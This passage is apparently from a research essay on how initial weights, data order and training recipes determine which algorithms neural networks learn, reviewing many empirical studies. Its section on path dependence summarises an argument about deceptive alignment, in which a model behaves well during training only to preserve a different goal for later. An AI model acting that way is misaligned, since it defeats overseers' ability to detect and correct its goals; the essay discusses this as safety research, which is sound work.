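where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. From about step 10,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, kappa stayed around 0.5. If a question has four equally popular options, two models agree by chance 25% of the time, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of the questions. Agreement had been higher at around step 1,000, possibly because all the models were still choosing the same wrong answers.

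*PolyPythias* also tested how well simple classifiers could extract grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal activity, and the results were similar across seeds. But two models can contain the same information and process it with different circuits. The study is good evidence that the recipe determines the general course of training, and perhaps the timing of some abilities, but it doesn't show that the models learned the same mechanisms.

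*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) adds that larger models' predictions became more alike again across seeds late in training, while smaller models' never did. Predictions for frequent words and function words (such as "the" and "of") also converged faster and more reliably than those for rarer words and content words.

Two of the 50 runs in *PolyPythias*, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model size, had sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy. To see how they differed from the others, van der Wal and colleagues measured the size and spread of the weights at each checkpoint and used a statistical model to divide each run into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. Long before their scores fell, the two outliers had entered the third state too early and missed the usual transition to the fourth.

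For the largest models, the number of checkpoints in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final scores. But this fit used only ten runs, and the outliers caused most of the variation. Among the 160-million-weight models, which had no outliers, the same method accounted for only 3%. The method describes failed runs well, but it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the largest models' final scores reliably.

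The outliers also show that a recipe's odds are hard to measure when each run takes a lot of compute. Two failures in ten runs suggest a failure rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from about 3% to 56%.

### Why did this run end up here?

Knowing a recipe's odds exactly would not explain why a particular run ended up in one cluster and not the other, because all runs of the recipe have the same odds.

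Li and colleagues used only depth, number of heads and weight decay to predict which networks would follow the nesting rule. On randomly chosen networks, their predictor ranked a nesting network above a non-nesting one 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But networks with identical settings always receive the same prediction, so all of this success comes from differences between recipes.

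In a second experiment, the researchers held out all 30 networks with a given depth and weight decay, fitted the predictor to the others and tested it on the held-out group. Its success rate fell to 54%. This is unsurprising, because the networks in each group differed only in their seeds and number of heads, and the number of heads hardly mattered.

A property of the individual networks was a better predictor. Some had an attention head that, on familiar strings, distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Predicting from the presence of such a head gave a success rate of 85% in the first test and 73% in the second. The recipe therefore left detectable differences inside the networks, but Li and colleagues measured them after training, too late for a forecast.

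These heads can reliably indicate which rule a network follows even if they make the network less likely to follow it. When the researchers forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, some networks followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. But networks with another type of head, which was just as strongly associated with nesting, followed it more often.

The initial weights can also contain useful information that the odds leave out, as the initial signals of the frequencies do in modular addition. The recipe view is therefore incomplete, at least at this level of detail. Most of the studies that support it counted outcomes without searching the initial weights for a predictor, so they can't show that none exists.

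Counting how many runs succeed does not show what caused them to succeed. If half of all runs succeed, it might be that half of the possible initial weights always lead to success and the rest never do, or that every set of initial weights succeeds half the time, depending on the data order. Both would produce the same two clusters of outcomes. Telling them apart requires training repeatedly from the same initial weights with different data orders. In Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiment, the data order was fixed, so the differences between runs came from the initial weights alone. In the parentheses experiment, initial weights and data order had effects of similar size.

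Knowing the odds may be enough for a developer who can train many networks and keep the good ones. Changing the data so that 90% of runs succeed instead of 50% is useful even if nobody knows what distinguishes the remaining failures. But a developer who can train only one large network needs to know how that run will turn out.

### High and low path dependence

A related debate in AI safety concerns how much the course of training matters. Evan Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar distinguish between high and low path dependence. When path dependence is high, a trained network's behaviour depends strongly on details of how training went, such as which features it learned first. When it is low, training arrives at much the same solution by almost any route, so one could predict the result from general biases of the training process alone, such as a bias towards simple solutions.

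The distinction matters to them because it affects whether early training can shape a model's later goals. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2022) considers a model that behaves well during training solely to preserve a different goal that it will pursue later. Behavioural tests during training couldn't distinguish this model from one that had the intended goal, so one has to ask which of the two training is more likely to produce.

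If path dependence is high, the goal a model ends up with could depend on the order in which it learns things. If it acquires the intended goal before it understands how its training works, further training puts little pressure on that goal to change. If it understands its training first, Hubinger thinks deception is the easier next step. High path dependence might also let developers check a model's goals partway through training, correct them, and expect the correction to last. If path dependence is low, later training could undo the correction, and developers would need to change which goals the whole training process favours.

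Hubinger thinks deception is the more likely result in both cases. Robert Kirk, commenting on the talk, suggests that good goals might be easier to establish early in training, because deception requires a model that can plan far ahead.

The talk cites evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes respond very differently to unfamiliar inputs, which suggests high path dependence. Grokking suggests low path dependence, because a network that has spent a long time memorizing can still learn an exact algorithm. The answer can also depend on the level of description, since the modular-addition networks used the same algorithm but with different frequencies.

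Differences between seeds also do not prove high path dependence. The initial weights might determine the outcome so firmly that later training could not easily change it. Qin and colleagues' question-forming networks show that a network's behaviour partway through training does not necessarily predict its final behaviour.

### When seeds agree but a small change matters

Early training could still matter even if nearly all seeds lead to the same mechanism, because random starts are only a sample of the ways training could begin. Suppose only one random start in 10¹⁵ leads to a different mechanism. Experiments that vary the seed would be unlikely to find it. Yet picking out one possibility among 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, and a simple deliberate change to training could also lead to that mechanism.

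A small demonstration with toy data shows how this could work. A two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, was trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on the total size of its weights, then trained further without it. The resulting boundary between the classes differed from the one produced by never using the penalty, and the difference lasted at least 5,000 steps.

One objection is that this isn't path dependence. If ordinary random training almost always produces the same mechanism, the path makes no practical difference to anyone who trains in the ordinary way. This is partly a disagreement about what "path dependence" means. A defender of the recipe view could also say that the penalty and the timing of its removal are part of the recipe.

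Even so, the two training procedures produced different results despite being identical after step 100, so the first 100 steps must have mattered, even if changing the seed would not have. Developers who hope to shape a model's goals early can choose how training begins, so the effect of deliberate changes is more relevant to them than the agreement between seeds.

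## The view that only the full combination decides

On the most pessimistic of the four views, the result of a training run depends on how the initial weights and the data order combine, so no short description of the starting point explains why one run succeeds and another fails. The training recipe's odds of success don't explain this either.

Suppose there are two sets of initial weights and two data orders, and the four possible runs turn out like this:

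| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights A | succeeds | fails |
| Weights B | fails | succeeds |

Each set of weights succeeds half the time, and so does each data order. The two together determine the result, but neither helps predict it alone. Statisticians call the effect of one factor, averaged over the other, its main effect. The interaction is the variation that the main effects leave unexplained, which in this table is all of it.

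Experiments that vary one factor at a time can't detect this. With data order 1, switching from weights A to weights B turns success into failure. With weights A, switching the data order does the same. Either experiment alone would suggest that the factor it varied decides the outcome. Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting experiment used only one data order, so the same initial weights might have led to the other algorithm under a different order. To find out, researchers need a crossed design, in which they train a network for every combination of initial weights and data order.

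The outcome can be predictable even if initial weights and data order interact. Suppose every set of weights and every data order had a hidden label, plus or minus, and a run succeeded exactly when the two labels matched. With 1,000 sets of weights and 1,000 orders, 2,000 labels would predict a million runs, even though neither factor alone would predict anything. The pessimistic view also requires that no such rule exists, so that the only way to find out every outcome is to train every network.

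### Crossing weights and data orders in BERT

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on four language tasks, each time adding a new output layer with 2,048 random weights, 0.0006% of the model's total. For three small tasks, they combined each of 25 sets of output weights with each of 25 data orders. For the fourth, larger task, they used 15 of each, bringing the total to 2,100 runs.

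The table shows the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average:

| Task | All runs | Runs with the same initial weights | Runs with the same data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing paraphrases | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| Judging grammar | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Judging sentiment (larger dataset) | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

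Runs with the same initial weights varied in score almost as much as runs overall, so the weights alone did not determine the score. Fixing the other factor also reduced the spread only slightly. The remaining spread may come from interaction between the two factors, but each combination ran only once, so it may also include other noise, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

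On the three small tasks, many runs failed, ending up about as accurate as always giving the most common answer. The experiment therefore provides evidence mainly about which runs fail to learn, and much less about which of two working mechanisms a successful run learns.

Dodge and colleagues also found main effects of initial weights and of data order. On every task, the set of weights with the highest average score did significantly better than the set with the lowest, and the same was true of data orders. But comparing only the two extremes overstates the significance of the difference, because 25 sets of weights form 300 possible pairs. After a strict correction for this, only two of the eight comparisons remain significant, initial weights on the paraphrase task and data orders on the sentiment task.

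There is better evidence that some initial weights are good in general. One set ranked first on two of the tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. The same set could be used on all four because each task required a choice between two answers. Each task had different training examples, so one lucky data order can't explain the set's success. Dodge and colleagues left the question of what such weights have in common to later research.

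Early training may predict a run's result even if nobody can predict it from the starting point. On the small tasks, a run's rank partway through the first of three passes through the data correlated strongly with its final rank. On the sentiment task, the correlation took two passes to become strong. Dodge and colleagues used it to save compute by starting many runs, stopping the weakest early and finishing the rest. With enough compute for 20 full runs on the paraphrase task, the best plan was to start 41 and continue only the top 11 after 30% of training (41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20). For the same compute, early stopping gave small but fairly consistent improvements over finishing every run, although the researchers chose the cut-off points using the same runs on which they measured the improvement.

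### Weights that tolerate any data order

Data order may also matter more for some initial weights than for others. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100. Ten networks trained with the same data order but different initial weights were all perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely.

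The researchers then crossed three sets of initial weights with five data orders. Accuracy on long numbers often varied widely between orders for the same weights, but some weights did well almost regardless of the order. This is also an interaction, since the effect of the order depends on the weights. It is milder than the one in the two-by-two table, because knowing that a run had the robust weights is enough to predict success.

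The sample is too small to show how common such weights are, or even that they exist. If each run had a 50% chance of success regardless of its weights, there would be a 9% probability that at least one of three sets of weights succeeded with all five orders.

The large differences in accuracy also don't show that the networks learned different algorithms. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Excluding two runs that got almost nothing right, more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit problems had only one wrong digit. A network that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time would solve about 90% of these problems, while one that gets each digit right 99% of the time would solve only about 37%. Both could use the same algorithm, with one slightly more reliable than the other. The parentheses experiment is better evidence because its networks did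 follow different rules. Li and colleagues found that changing either the weights or the order could shift out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in extreme cases.

### A lottery of pretraining seeds

Yang and Park (2026) make the clearest case for the pessimistic view in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small transformers, each with a different seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so the networks had to infer the cities' relative positions from these statements.

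Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each connect a pair of cities. The four cities in each training question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups, so a network needed a single map that contained both. The networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 62 of the 278 networks scored above 20.5%, the threshold for counting as real generalization.

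To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers fine-tuned seven of the networks 14 times each, with different data orders. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the scores. The researchers had chosen these seven to cover the full range of scores, which makes the seed's share larger. Among 43 networks chosen at random, with ten fine-tuning runs each, the seed's share was 73.6%.

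Yang and Park also took ten seeds, separated their initial weights from their data orders, and pretrained a network for each of the 90 new combinations. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its weights did on average with other orders (r = −0.12) nor how well its order did with other weights (r = 0.02). The best of the ten seeds had scored about 41%, but its weights averaged 15% with the other orders, and its order averaged 18% with the other weights. The best new combination scored 36%, although the two seeds it came from had scored 30% and 25%.

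This resembles the two-by-two table. The seed matters a great deal because it fixes both factors, but neither factor seems to matter much on its own. However, the two correlations come from only ten seeds, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.55 for the weights and from −0.62 to 0.64 for the order. Even if the initial weights alone accounted for a fifth of the variance, the expected correlation would be only about 0.37. So neither factor is likely to decide most of the outcome by itself, but the experiment can't rule out a modest main effect.

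Each cell of the grid also holds only one run, so the interaction can't be separated from any variation between repeat runs of the same combination. Fine-tuning noise accounted for about a quarter of the variance among the 43 random networks. Training several networks per cell would show how much of the apparent interaction is repeatable.

### What the pretrained network contains

Yang and Park argue that the combination of weights and data order takes effect through the network's representation, the pattern of internal activity that encodes each city. To test this, they changed the representation directly in a separate version of the experiment by supplying the true coordinates of every city to the network's internal layers. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy did not improve, so the gain depended on the correct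 geometry.

They also trained two poor networks to match the internal activity of one of the best, then fine-tuned them while still training them to match it. Accuracy rose from below 10% to 28% and 27%. When the poor networks were trained to match the good network's predictions instead, accuracy stayed at 7%. The result partly carried over to language models. Training the weakest of ten 160-million-weight models to match the activity of a model from a stronger seed raised its accuracy on two-step questions about invented people from 22% to 40%. A control that only kept the model close to its own earlier activity reached 26%.

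These results don't show what to measure in a network to predict its score. Simple summaries of the map's geometry hardly correlated with later accuracy. The best predictor was a linear formula for estimating the correct angle from the network's activity before any fine-tuning. The tenth of networks with the highest values on this predictor included 7 of the 15 best performers, compared with 1.5 expected by chance, but missed the other 8.

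The differences between networks emerged before pretraining ended. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of them from the checkpoint at which each first reached the same loss, which in some cases was only about a third of the way through pretraining. The results correlated at 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints. So even if the pessimistic view is right that the starting point doesn't predict the mechanism, a prediction could still be possible later in the run, once the weights and the data have interacted.

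### Three sources of randomness in an image generator

A study of image generators supports a less extreme position. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred networks to turn random noise into pictures. They scored each network with FID, which measures how far the overall statistics of 50,000 generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower scores are better. The training method adds fresh noise at every step, which is a source of randomness in addition to the initial weights and the data order.

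When the noise, initial weights and data order all varied, the standard deviation across 25 training runs was 0.438. Varying only the noise gave 0.336, only the initial weights 0.294, and only the data order 0.221. If the three sources acted separately, their variances (the squares of these figures) would add up to the total variance. Instead, they are 59%, 45% and 25% of the total, which add up to 129%.

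An interaction produces a sum above 100%, because every one-factor experiment that involves it counts it again. In the two-by-two table, the weights and the order would each appear to account for 100%. But with about 25 runs per condition, the estimates are too rough for the extra 29% to be conclusive evidence of an interaction.

Dufour and colleagues therefore also ran a crossed experiment, combining each of ten sets of initial weights with each of 15 pairings of data order and noise. Each pairing gives a ranking of the ten sets. Kendall's W measures how well such rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.41, compared with about 0.07 expected by chance. The best set of weights came first in 5 of the 15 pairings, and the worst came last in 8. Yet most sets were among the top three in some pairings and among the bottom three in others. The pairings had no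 detectable main effect. When they were ranked for each set of weights, W was 0.11 to 0.13, compared with about 0.10 expected by chance.

The initial weights carried some information about the result, but not enough to predict the winner reliably. However, this result was image quality, not the mechanism the network learned.

The researchers also found that the full combination fixes the score, though not the exact weights. They trained 24 networks with the same initial weights, data order and noise, leaving only the rounding differences between runs on several graphics chips. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the scores was 0.047, less than the variation from generating a new set of images with one network.

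### Changing a single weight

Another argument for the pessimistic view is that training can magnify tiny differences, so a summary that omits tiny details may leave out what decides the result. The main evidence comes from Kwok and colleagues, who found that changing a single weight of ResNet-20 at the start of training sends it to a different low-loss region, but that such a change matters much less after 0.5% of training (125 of 25,000 steps). They had removed all other randomness, including rounding differences between runs, and confirmed that two unaltered copies ended up identical.

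At the start of training, random alterations had much the same effect as ones that imitated an extra training step, so the sensitivity seems to come from the state of the untrained network rather than from a particular kind of change. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in step size both made training more stable, but together they did not remove the sensitivity.

When the researchers averaged the outputs of an original network and its altered copy, the combination tended to be more accurate the less similar the two networks' internal activity was. Averaging helps most when networks make different mistakes, so the two had probably learned somewhat different functions, not just different weights.

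The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, but the comparison is loose. In the standard linear approximation of a chaotic system, a small difference grows exponentially. Neither the distance between the ResNet-20 copies nor the loss barrier between them grew exponentially.

These results refute any simple rule for predicting the final region from a rough description of ResNet-20's initial weights. But a region is a very detailed outcome. Average test accuracy is a less detailed one, and it could have been predicted without looking at the initial weights, because it was between 88% and 90% under all the settings Kwok and colleagues tried with networks of this family.

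### Fine detail and coarse features

A coarse feature of an outcome can be predictable even when the fine details are sensitive to small changes. For example, moving a raindrop by a millimetre as it lands on a pitched roof changes its path down the tiles, but changes which gutter it reaches only if it lands very close to the ridge.

In modular addition, changing one of an embedding's 7,552 weights hardly alters the initial signal of any frequency. Ding and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between that signal and how often a frequency survives. A network with one altered weight could therefore end up in a different region and still use the frequencies with the strongest initial signals.

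Some coarse features of training persist even when every initial weight changes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much individual training texts moved a language model towards its own final weights. Literary texts were better aligned with this movement early in training, while scientific and technical texts became better aligned later. The pattern was broadly consistent across 18 combinations of model size, initial weights and data order, including runs in which only the weights or only the order changed.

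This result is compatible with the pessimistic view. A pattern that nearly all seeds share supports the view that the training recipe determines the mechanism, but it can't explain why two seeds differ. Rebutting the pessimistic view would require a coarse feature that differs between seeds but persists under small changes to the starting point.

Sorting would be a good task on which to look for a case where only the full combination of initial weights decides the mechanism. Researchers could train many pairs of networks to sort, with the two networks in each pair differing in one initial weight, and count how often they learn different algorithms. Under Gatmiry and colleagues' baseline settings, two unrelated networks would differ about 38% of the time. If the nearly identical pairs differed that often too, a summary that ignored the altered weight would have an error rate of at least 19%,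 because it would make the same prediction for both networks in a pair and be wrong about one whenever they differed. That is not much better than the 26% error rate from always predicting "single-stage".

If only 2% of the pairs differed, the minimum error would fall to 1%. A good predictor could then exist, but it might still be hard to find because the sets of weights that lead to each algorithm could form a complicated pattern.

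A crossed experiment on the same task would test the role of the data order. Researchers would need to run each combination several times and record which algorithm each network learned as well as its score. If some initial weights led to two-stage sorting under most data orders, the weights alone would help predict the algorithm. If the algorithm depended on the combination, researchers could look for a matching rule like the one with plus and minus labels, fit it to part of the grid and use it to predict the remaining cells. On the pessimistic view, repeated runs of one combination would agree, but no rule would beat the base rate on combinations it had not seen. Such a failure would be evidence only against the rules researchers had tried.

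## Whether changing the initial weights changes the algorithm

Researchers have steered networks towards particular solutions by changing their initial weights in several ways, so some properties of those weights affect which solution a network learns. But the properties they changed may not be the ones that make ordinary runs turn out differently.

### How the two sorting algorithms work

The clearest example is sorting, where Gatmiry and colleagues changed the type of algorithm their networks learned. In modular addition, only the variant changed. The sorting networks read a list and then write it out in increasing order, one number at a time. After writing 3 from the list 12, 3, 7, the network has to find the smallest number above 3, which is 7. The gap between 3 and 7 is 4.

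On lists of the training length, the first attention layer of a single-stage network gives noticeable weight to about 3.6 numbers on average, and the researchers think the layers without attention pick the right one from these. A single-stage network still works without its second attention layer, but removing the first attention layer reduces the accuracy of both types of network to zero.

Two-stage networks have narrower attention, with about 1.5 candidates in each layer, and the layers have different roles. The researchers tested these roles by forcing one layer at a time to attend to a wrong number and counting how often the network then wrote that number. It almost always did when they redirected the second layer, whatever the gap. When they redirected the first layer's direct contribution to the answer, it sometimes did at a gap of 1 but almost never at a gap of 20. The first layer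 also seems to narrow the second layer's search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to some larger number, the second layer mostly attended to numbers between the current number and that one.

This division of work helps with long lists because their numbers are closer together. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 128, that is 7.6 for a list of 16 numbers, about 2 for a list of 64, and 1 for a list of 128.

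However, a network that uses only one layer can still sort long lists well. When the researchers gave each layer two attention heads, every network at one of the sizes they tested was single-stage, and all of them sorted long lists well.

### Steering with the scale of a layer

The scale of a layer is the standard deviation of its random initial weights. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 seeds at each of several combinations of scales, on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 128:

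| Scale of layer 1 | Scale of layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |

Increasing the initial weights in one layer by 20% or 30% was therefore enough to determine the algorithm in every run. Most of the steered networks handled long lists as networks of their type normally do. But some of those with larger initial weights in the second layer relied on that layer more than usual and did worse on long lists.

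Steering was weaker in networks with four layers. When the layers started at equal scales, each network needed two, three or all four of its attention layers to sort. Halving the starting scale of the last three layers produced 14 single-stage networks out of 50.

The recipe also affects how often networks learn each algorithm, even at the same scale. Nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers up to 64, and most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. With numbers up to 256, the two-stage share fell from 100% to zero as the embedding grew from 32 to 80 coordinates. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that networks use the second layer when the task is hard for their size. The 26% figure is therefore specific to one recipe.

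### Why the larger layer might win

Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on which layer learns first. Larger initial weights produce larger gradients, so the layer that starts with larger weights develops useful structure first. If that is layer 1, it may solve the task before layer 2 has learned anything, leaving little error to train layer 2.

They call this explanation plausible, and their evidence for it comes from fully trained networks. In single-stage networks, layer 2 almost never attends to the number the network is about to write, as we would expect if training had never pushed that layer to become useful. But they do not report which layer developed first. The explanation also shows only why a head start for layer 1 could leave layer 2 unused, not why a head start for layer 2 leads to a network that uses both.

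Larger gradients do not necessarily mean larger steps here, because the networks were trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. Larger weights could still speed up learning, because attention depends on products of weights. If two weights are both 0.010, raising one of them by 0.001 adds 0.000010 to their product. If both are 0.013, the same step adds 0.000013, which is 30% more.

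*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports this general idea with a mathematical analysis of a different task. In that analysis, one component of a circuit is a product of several matrices, and it grows faster when the attention weights start larger. Experiments agreed qualitatively with the predictions for large initial weights, but when the weights started small, growth no longer followed the simple laws.

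A race between layers also can't fully explain the sorting results, because the outcome changed when Gatmiry and colleagues scaled both layers' initial weights up or down by the same factor. About half of the networks were two-stage at very small scales, and nearly all were single-stage at very large ones. At scales in between, the more common type varied with no simple trend.

The researchers interpret the even split at very small scales as a sign that the initialization gives almost no information about which algorithm a network will learn. This is true of the scale, but not necessarily of the individual weights. All the runs used the same data order, so unless rounding differences mattered, the initial weights must have determined which algorithm each network learned.

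### A circuit that wins because of a weight outside it

In sorting, the layer with the larger initial weights determines which algorithm the network learns. Musat and colleagues found a case where the corresponding rule fails. They trained transformers with three single-head attention layers to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Two layers are enough for this task. The earlier layer stores, at each position, the token that came just before. The later layer finds a position where the stored token matches the current one, and the network outputs the token at that position.

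Three pairs of layers could perform the task: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Each pair needs its own link, a set of weights that the later layer uses to match the current token against what the earlier layer stored. The researchers gave the 1–2 link and the 2–3 link random starting strengths between 0 and 0.6 and set everything else to zero. After training, they tested each pair's circuit on its own and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

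The simplest prediction is that a circuit wins if its own link starts large. The results followed a different pattern, roughly as follows:

| 1–2 link at the start | 2–3 link at the start | Circuit that tends to win |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | 2–3 |
| Large | Small | 1–3 |
| Large | Large | 1–2 |

Only the first row fits the prediction. In the second row, the winning circuit's own link started at zero. In the third, the 1–2 circuit needed a strong 2–3 link to win, even though it doesn't use that link.

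Musat and colleagues attribute this to whether the circuits can share layers. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits both need layer 1 to store the preceding token, so they can help each other. A strong 1–2 link makes it useful for layer 1 to store this token, and layer 3 can then use it too. The 2–3 circuit conflicts with the 1–2 circuit because it needs layer 2 to store tokens instead of searching for them. It also conflicts with the 1–3 circuit because it needs layer 3 to search what layer 2 stored instead of what layer 1 stored.

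A strong 2–3 link can therefore help the 1–2 circuit indirectly. It strengthens the 2–3 circuit, which holds back the 1–3 circuit, the 1–2 circuit's closest competitor. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation and say the training curves of 12 runs appear to support it. A direct test would be to start both links large but prevent layer 2 from learning to store tokens. The 2–3 circuit could then never form, and if the explanation is right, the 1–3 circuit should win.

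The largest-start rule works better for a single neuron in modular addition because the frequencies there hardly affect each other early in training. Where circuits help and hinder one another, a predictor has to include the weights of the circuits that compete with a given circuit, and of the circuits that compete with those.

In this experiment, two numbers predicted well which circuit would win across several thousand seeds. The boundaries between the 2–3 circuit and the other two were very sharp, although the boundary between the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits was not. But the researchers had removed most other possible influences by setting the other strengths to zero and resetting the network after every step so that only seven quantities could change. In an ordinary randomly initialized network, all seven would start at nonzero values, along with many others. The experiment proves that weights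 outside a circuit can determine whether it wins, but not that two numbers would be enough to predict the winner in practice.

Scale can matter even when it doesn't affect what the network initially computes. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1. Changing them to 2 and 0.5 leaves the neuron's contribution the same for every input. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) constructed networks that differed only in this balance and made identical predictions before and after training. In one, all the neurons ended up sharing a feature, while in the other a single neuron acquired it and the contributions of the rest vanished. Predictions of where a network will locate a feature can therefore fail if they are based only on the network's initial behaviour.

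### Inference or memorization

Changing the scale of all the initial weights can affect whether a network learns a general rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, used four symbols that each stand for an operation: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Each example contained a number followed by two symbols, and the network had to apply both operations to the number.

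The researchers trained the networks on correct answers for 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols. For "subtract 2, subtract 8", they gave a deliberately wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10, where x is the input number. They left "subtract 8, subtract 2" out of training and used it as the test. A network that had learned the separate operations would answer x − 10, while one that treated the two symbols as a unit, regardless of their order, would copy the wrong answer, x − 6.

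Networks with small initial weights tended to output x − 10, while those with larger initial weights tended to output x − 6. Deep networks with still larger initial weights had poor accuracy even on pairs seen in training. The researchers set the standard deviation of each layer's initial weights to 1/d^γ, where d is the layer's number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.1 at γ = 0.5 and 0.025 at γ = 0.8.

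The networks also differed internally. In those that answered x − 6, the first layer merged the two symbols into one representation that was the same in either order. In those that answered x − 10, each symbol had its own operation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small weights finds the solution with the fewest parts because it has to build up its capacity gradually. Learning the operations takes four parts, learning the pairs regardless of order takes ten, and memorizing the answer for every pair and number takes far more.

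These results show which solution each scale favours, but not how often two seeds with the same settings would learn different solutions. This is because the researchers trained each seed with nine step sizes, took the best score for each of the two answers separately, and then averaged over three seeds.

In a follow-up study, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) dropped the wrong answers and left out both orders of one pair. They again found that small initial weights helped networks handle the missing pairs, and that strong weight decay also helped. If the solution depends on keeping the weights small during training, a small initial scale is only one way to do that.

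*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller initial weights also improved language model pretraining, with the largest gains on tasks that require reasoning. This fits the results on small networks, but we cannot tell from better scores which algorithms the models learned.

### When training erases the initial scale

How long the initial scale matters depends on the other training settings. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from 25 initial scales, with ten seeds for each. They measured the spread, the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

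With plain gradient descent and small steps, the spread was 26.5 percentage points, although every scale led to at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed the spread. With the optimizers Adam, AdamW and Muon, it was only 4 to 5 points. It disappeared under a standard, well-tuned recipe with large steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images.

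This does not necessarily conflict with the sorting results, although the sorting networks also trained with AdamW. Das and colleagues measured accuracy on familiar kinds of images, and the initial scale may still affect the algorithm when the training recipe removes its effect on accuracy. In sorting, networks of both types sorted lists of the training length perfectly, so the equivalent measure would have shown no effect of initial scale there either.

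### Changing the learning rule instead

Researchers can also keep the initial weights the same and change how the network learns. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained on addition modulo 31 with the same initial weights and training data but different learning rules. A learning rule here means both the optimizer and the method of calculating each neuron's error signal.

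With ordinary training, some neurons received much weaker signals than others. Weight decay outweighed these signals, and the neurons faded. In the modified rule, the researchers rescaled the gradient of each neuron's input weights so that all neurons received signals of equal size, but they left its direction unchanged. They then measured how many neurons the network effectively used:

effective number = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²,

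where aⱼ is the overall size of neuron j's output weights. If two of four neurons have size 1 and the others have size 0, the effective number is 2²/2 = 2.

The effective number of neurons in use rose from about 154 to about 254 of 256, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The networks still added numbers by placing them on circles. Those that used nearly all their neurons were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random, but those with spare neurons learned subtraction about 2.4 times as fast.

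The number of neurons in use depended far more on the learning rule than on the initial weights, varying a great deal between rules but little between seeds. Early training didn't determine it either. When the researchers switched to the modified rule after a network had grokked, the share of neurons in use rose from 60% to above 95% within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98%.

Some learning rules had a larger effect. Networks trained with feedback alignment, which replaces part of the gradient calculation with fixed random numbers, memorized the training sums but got almost no other sums right within 15,000 epochs. The same initial weights can therefore lead to the circle algorithm under one learning rule and to memorization under another.

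### Initial weights chosen by search

The experiments with scale change one simple property of random weights. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025), Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues tested how much carefully chosen initial weights could influence learning. They chose the weights by meta-learning, which trains a network briefly on many related tasks and adjusts its initial weights so that it learns the next task faster. They trained 430 models this way, from four families: simple fully connected networks, image networks, recurrent networks and transformers.

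In one task, the networks had to work out a rule, such as "red and striped", from a few examples. With ten examples and random initial weights, the average accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 77.5% to 85.9%, depending on the architecture and on how the researchers presented the objects. Meta-learned initial weights almost removed the effect of the architecture, and the average accuracy after a single step ranged from 93.5% to 94.7%.

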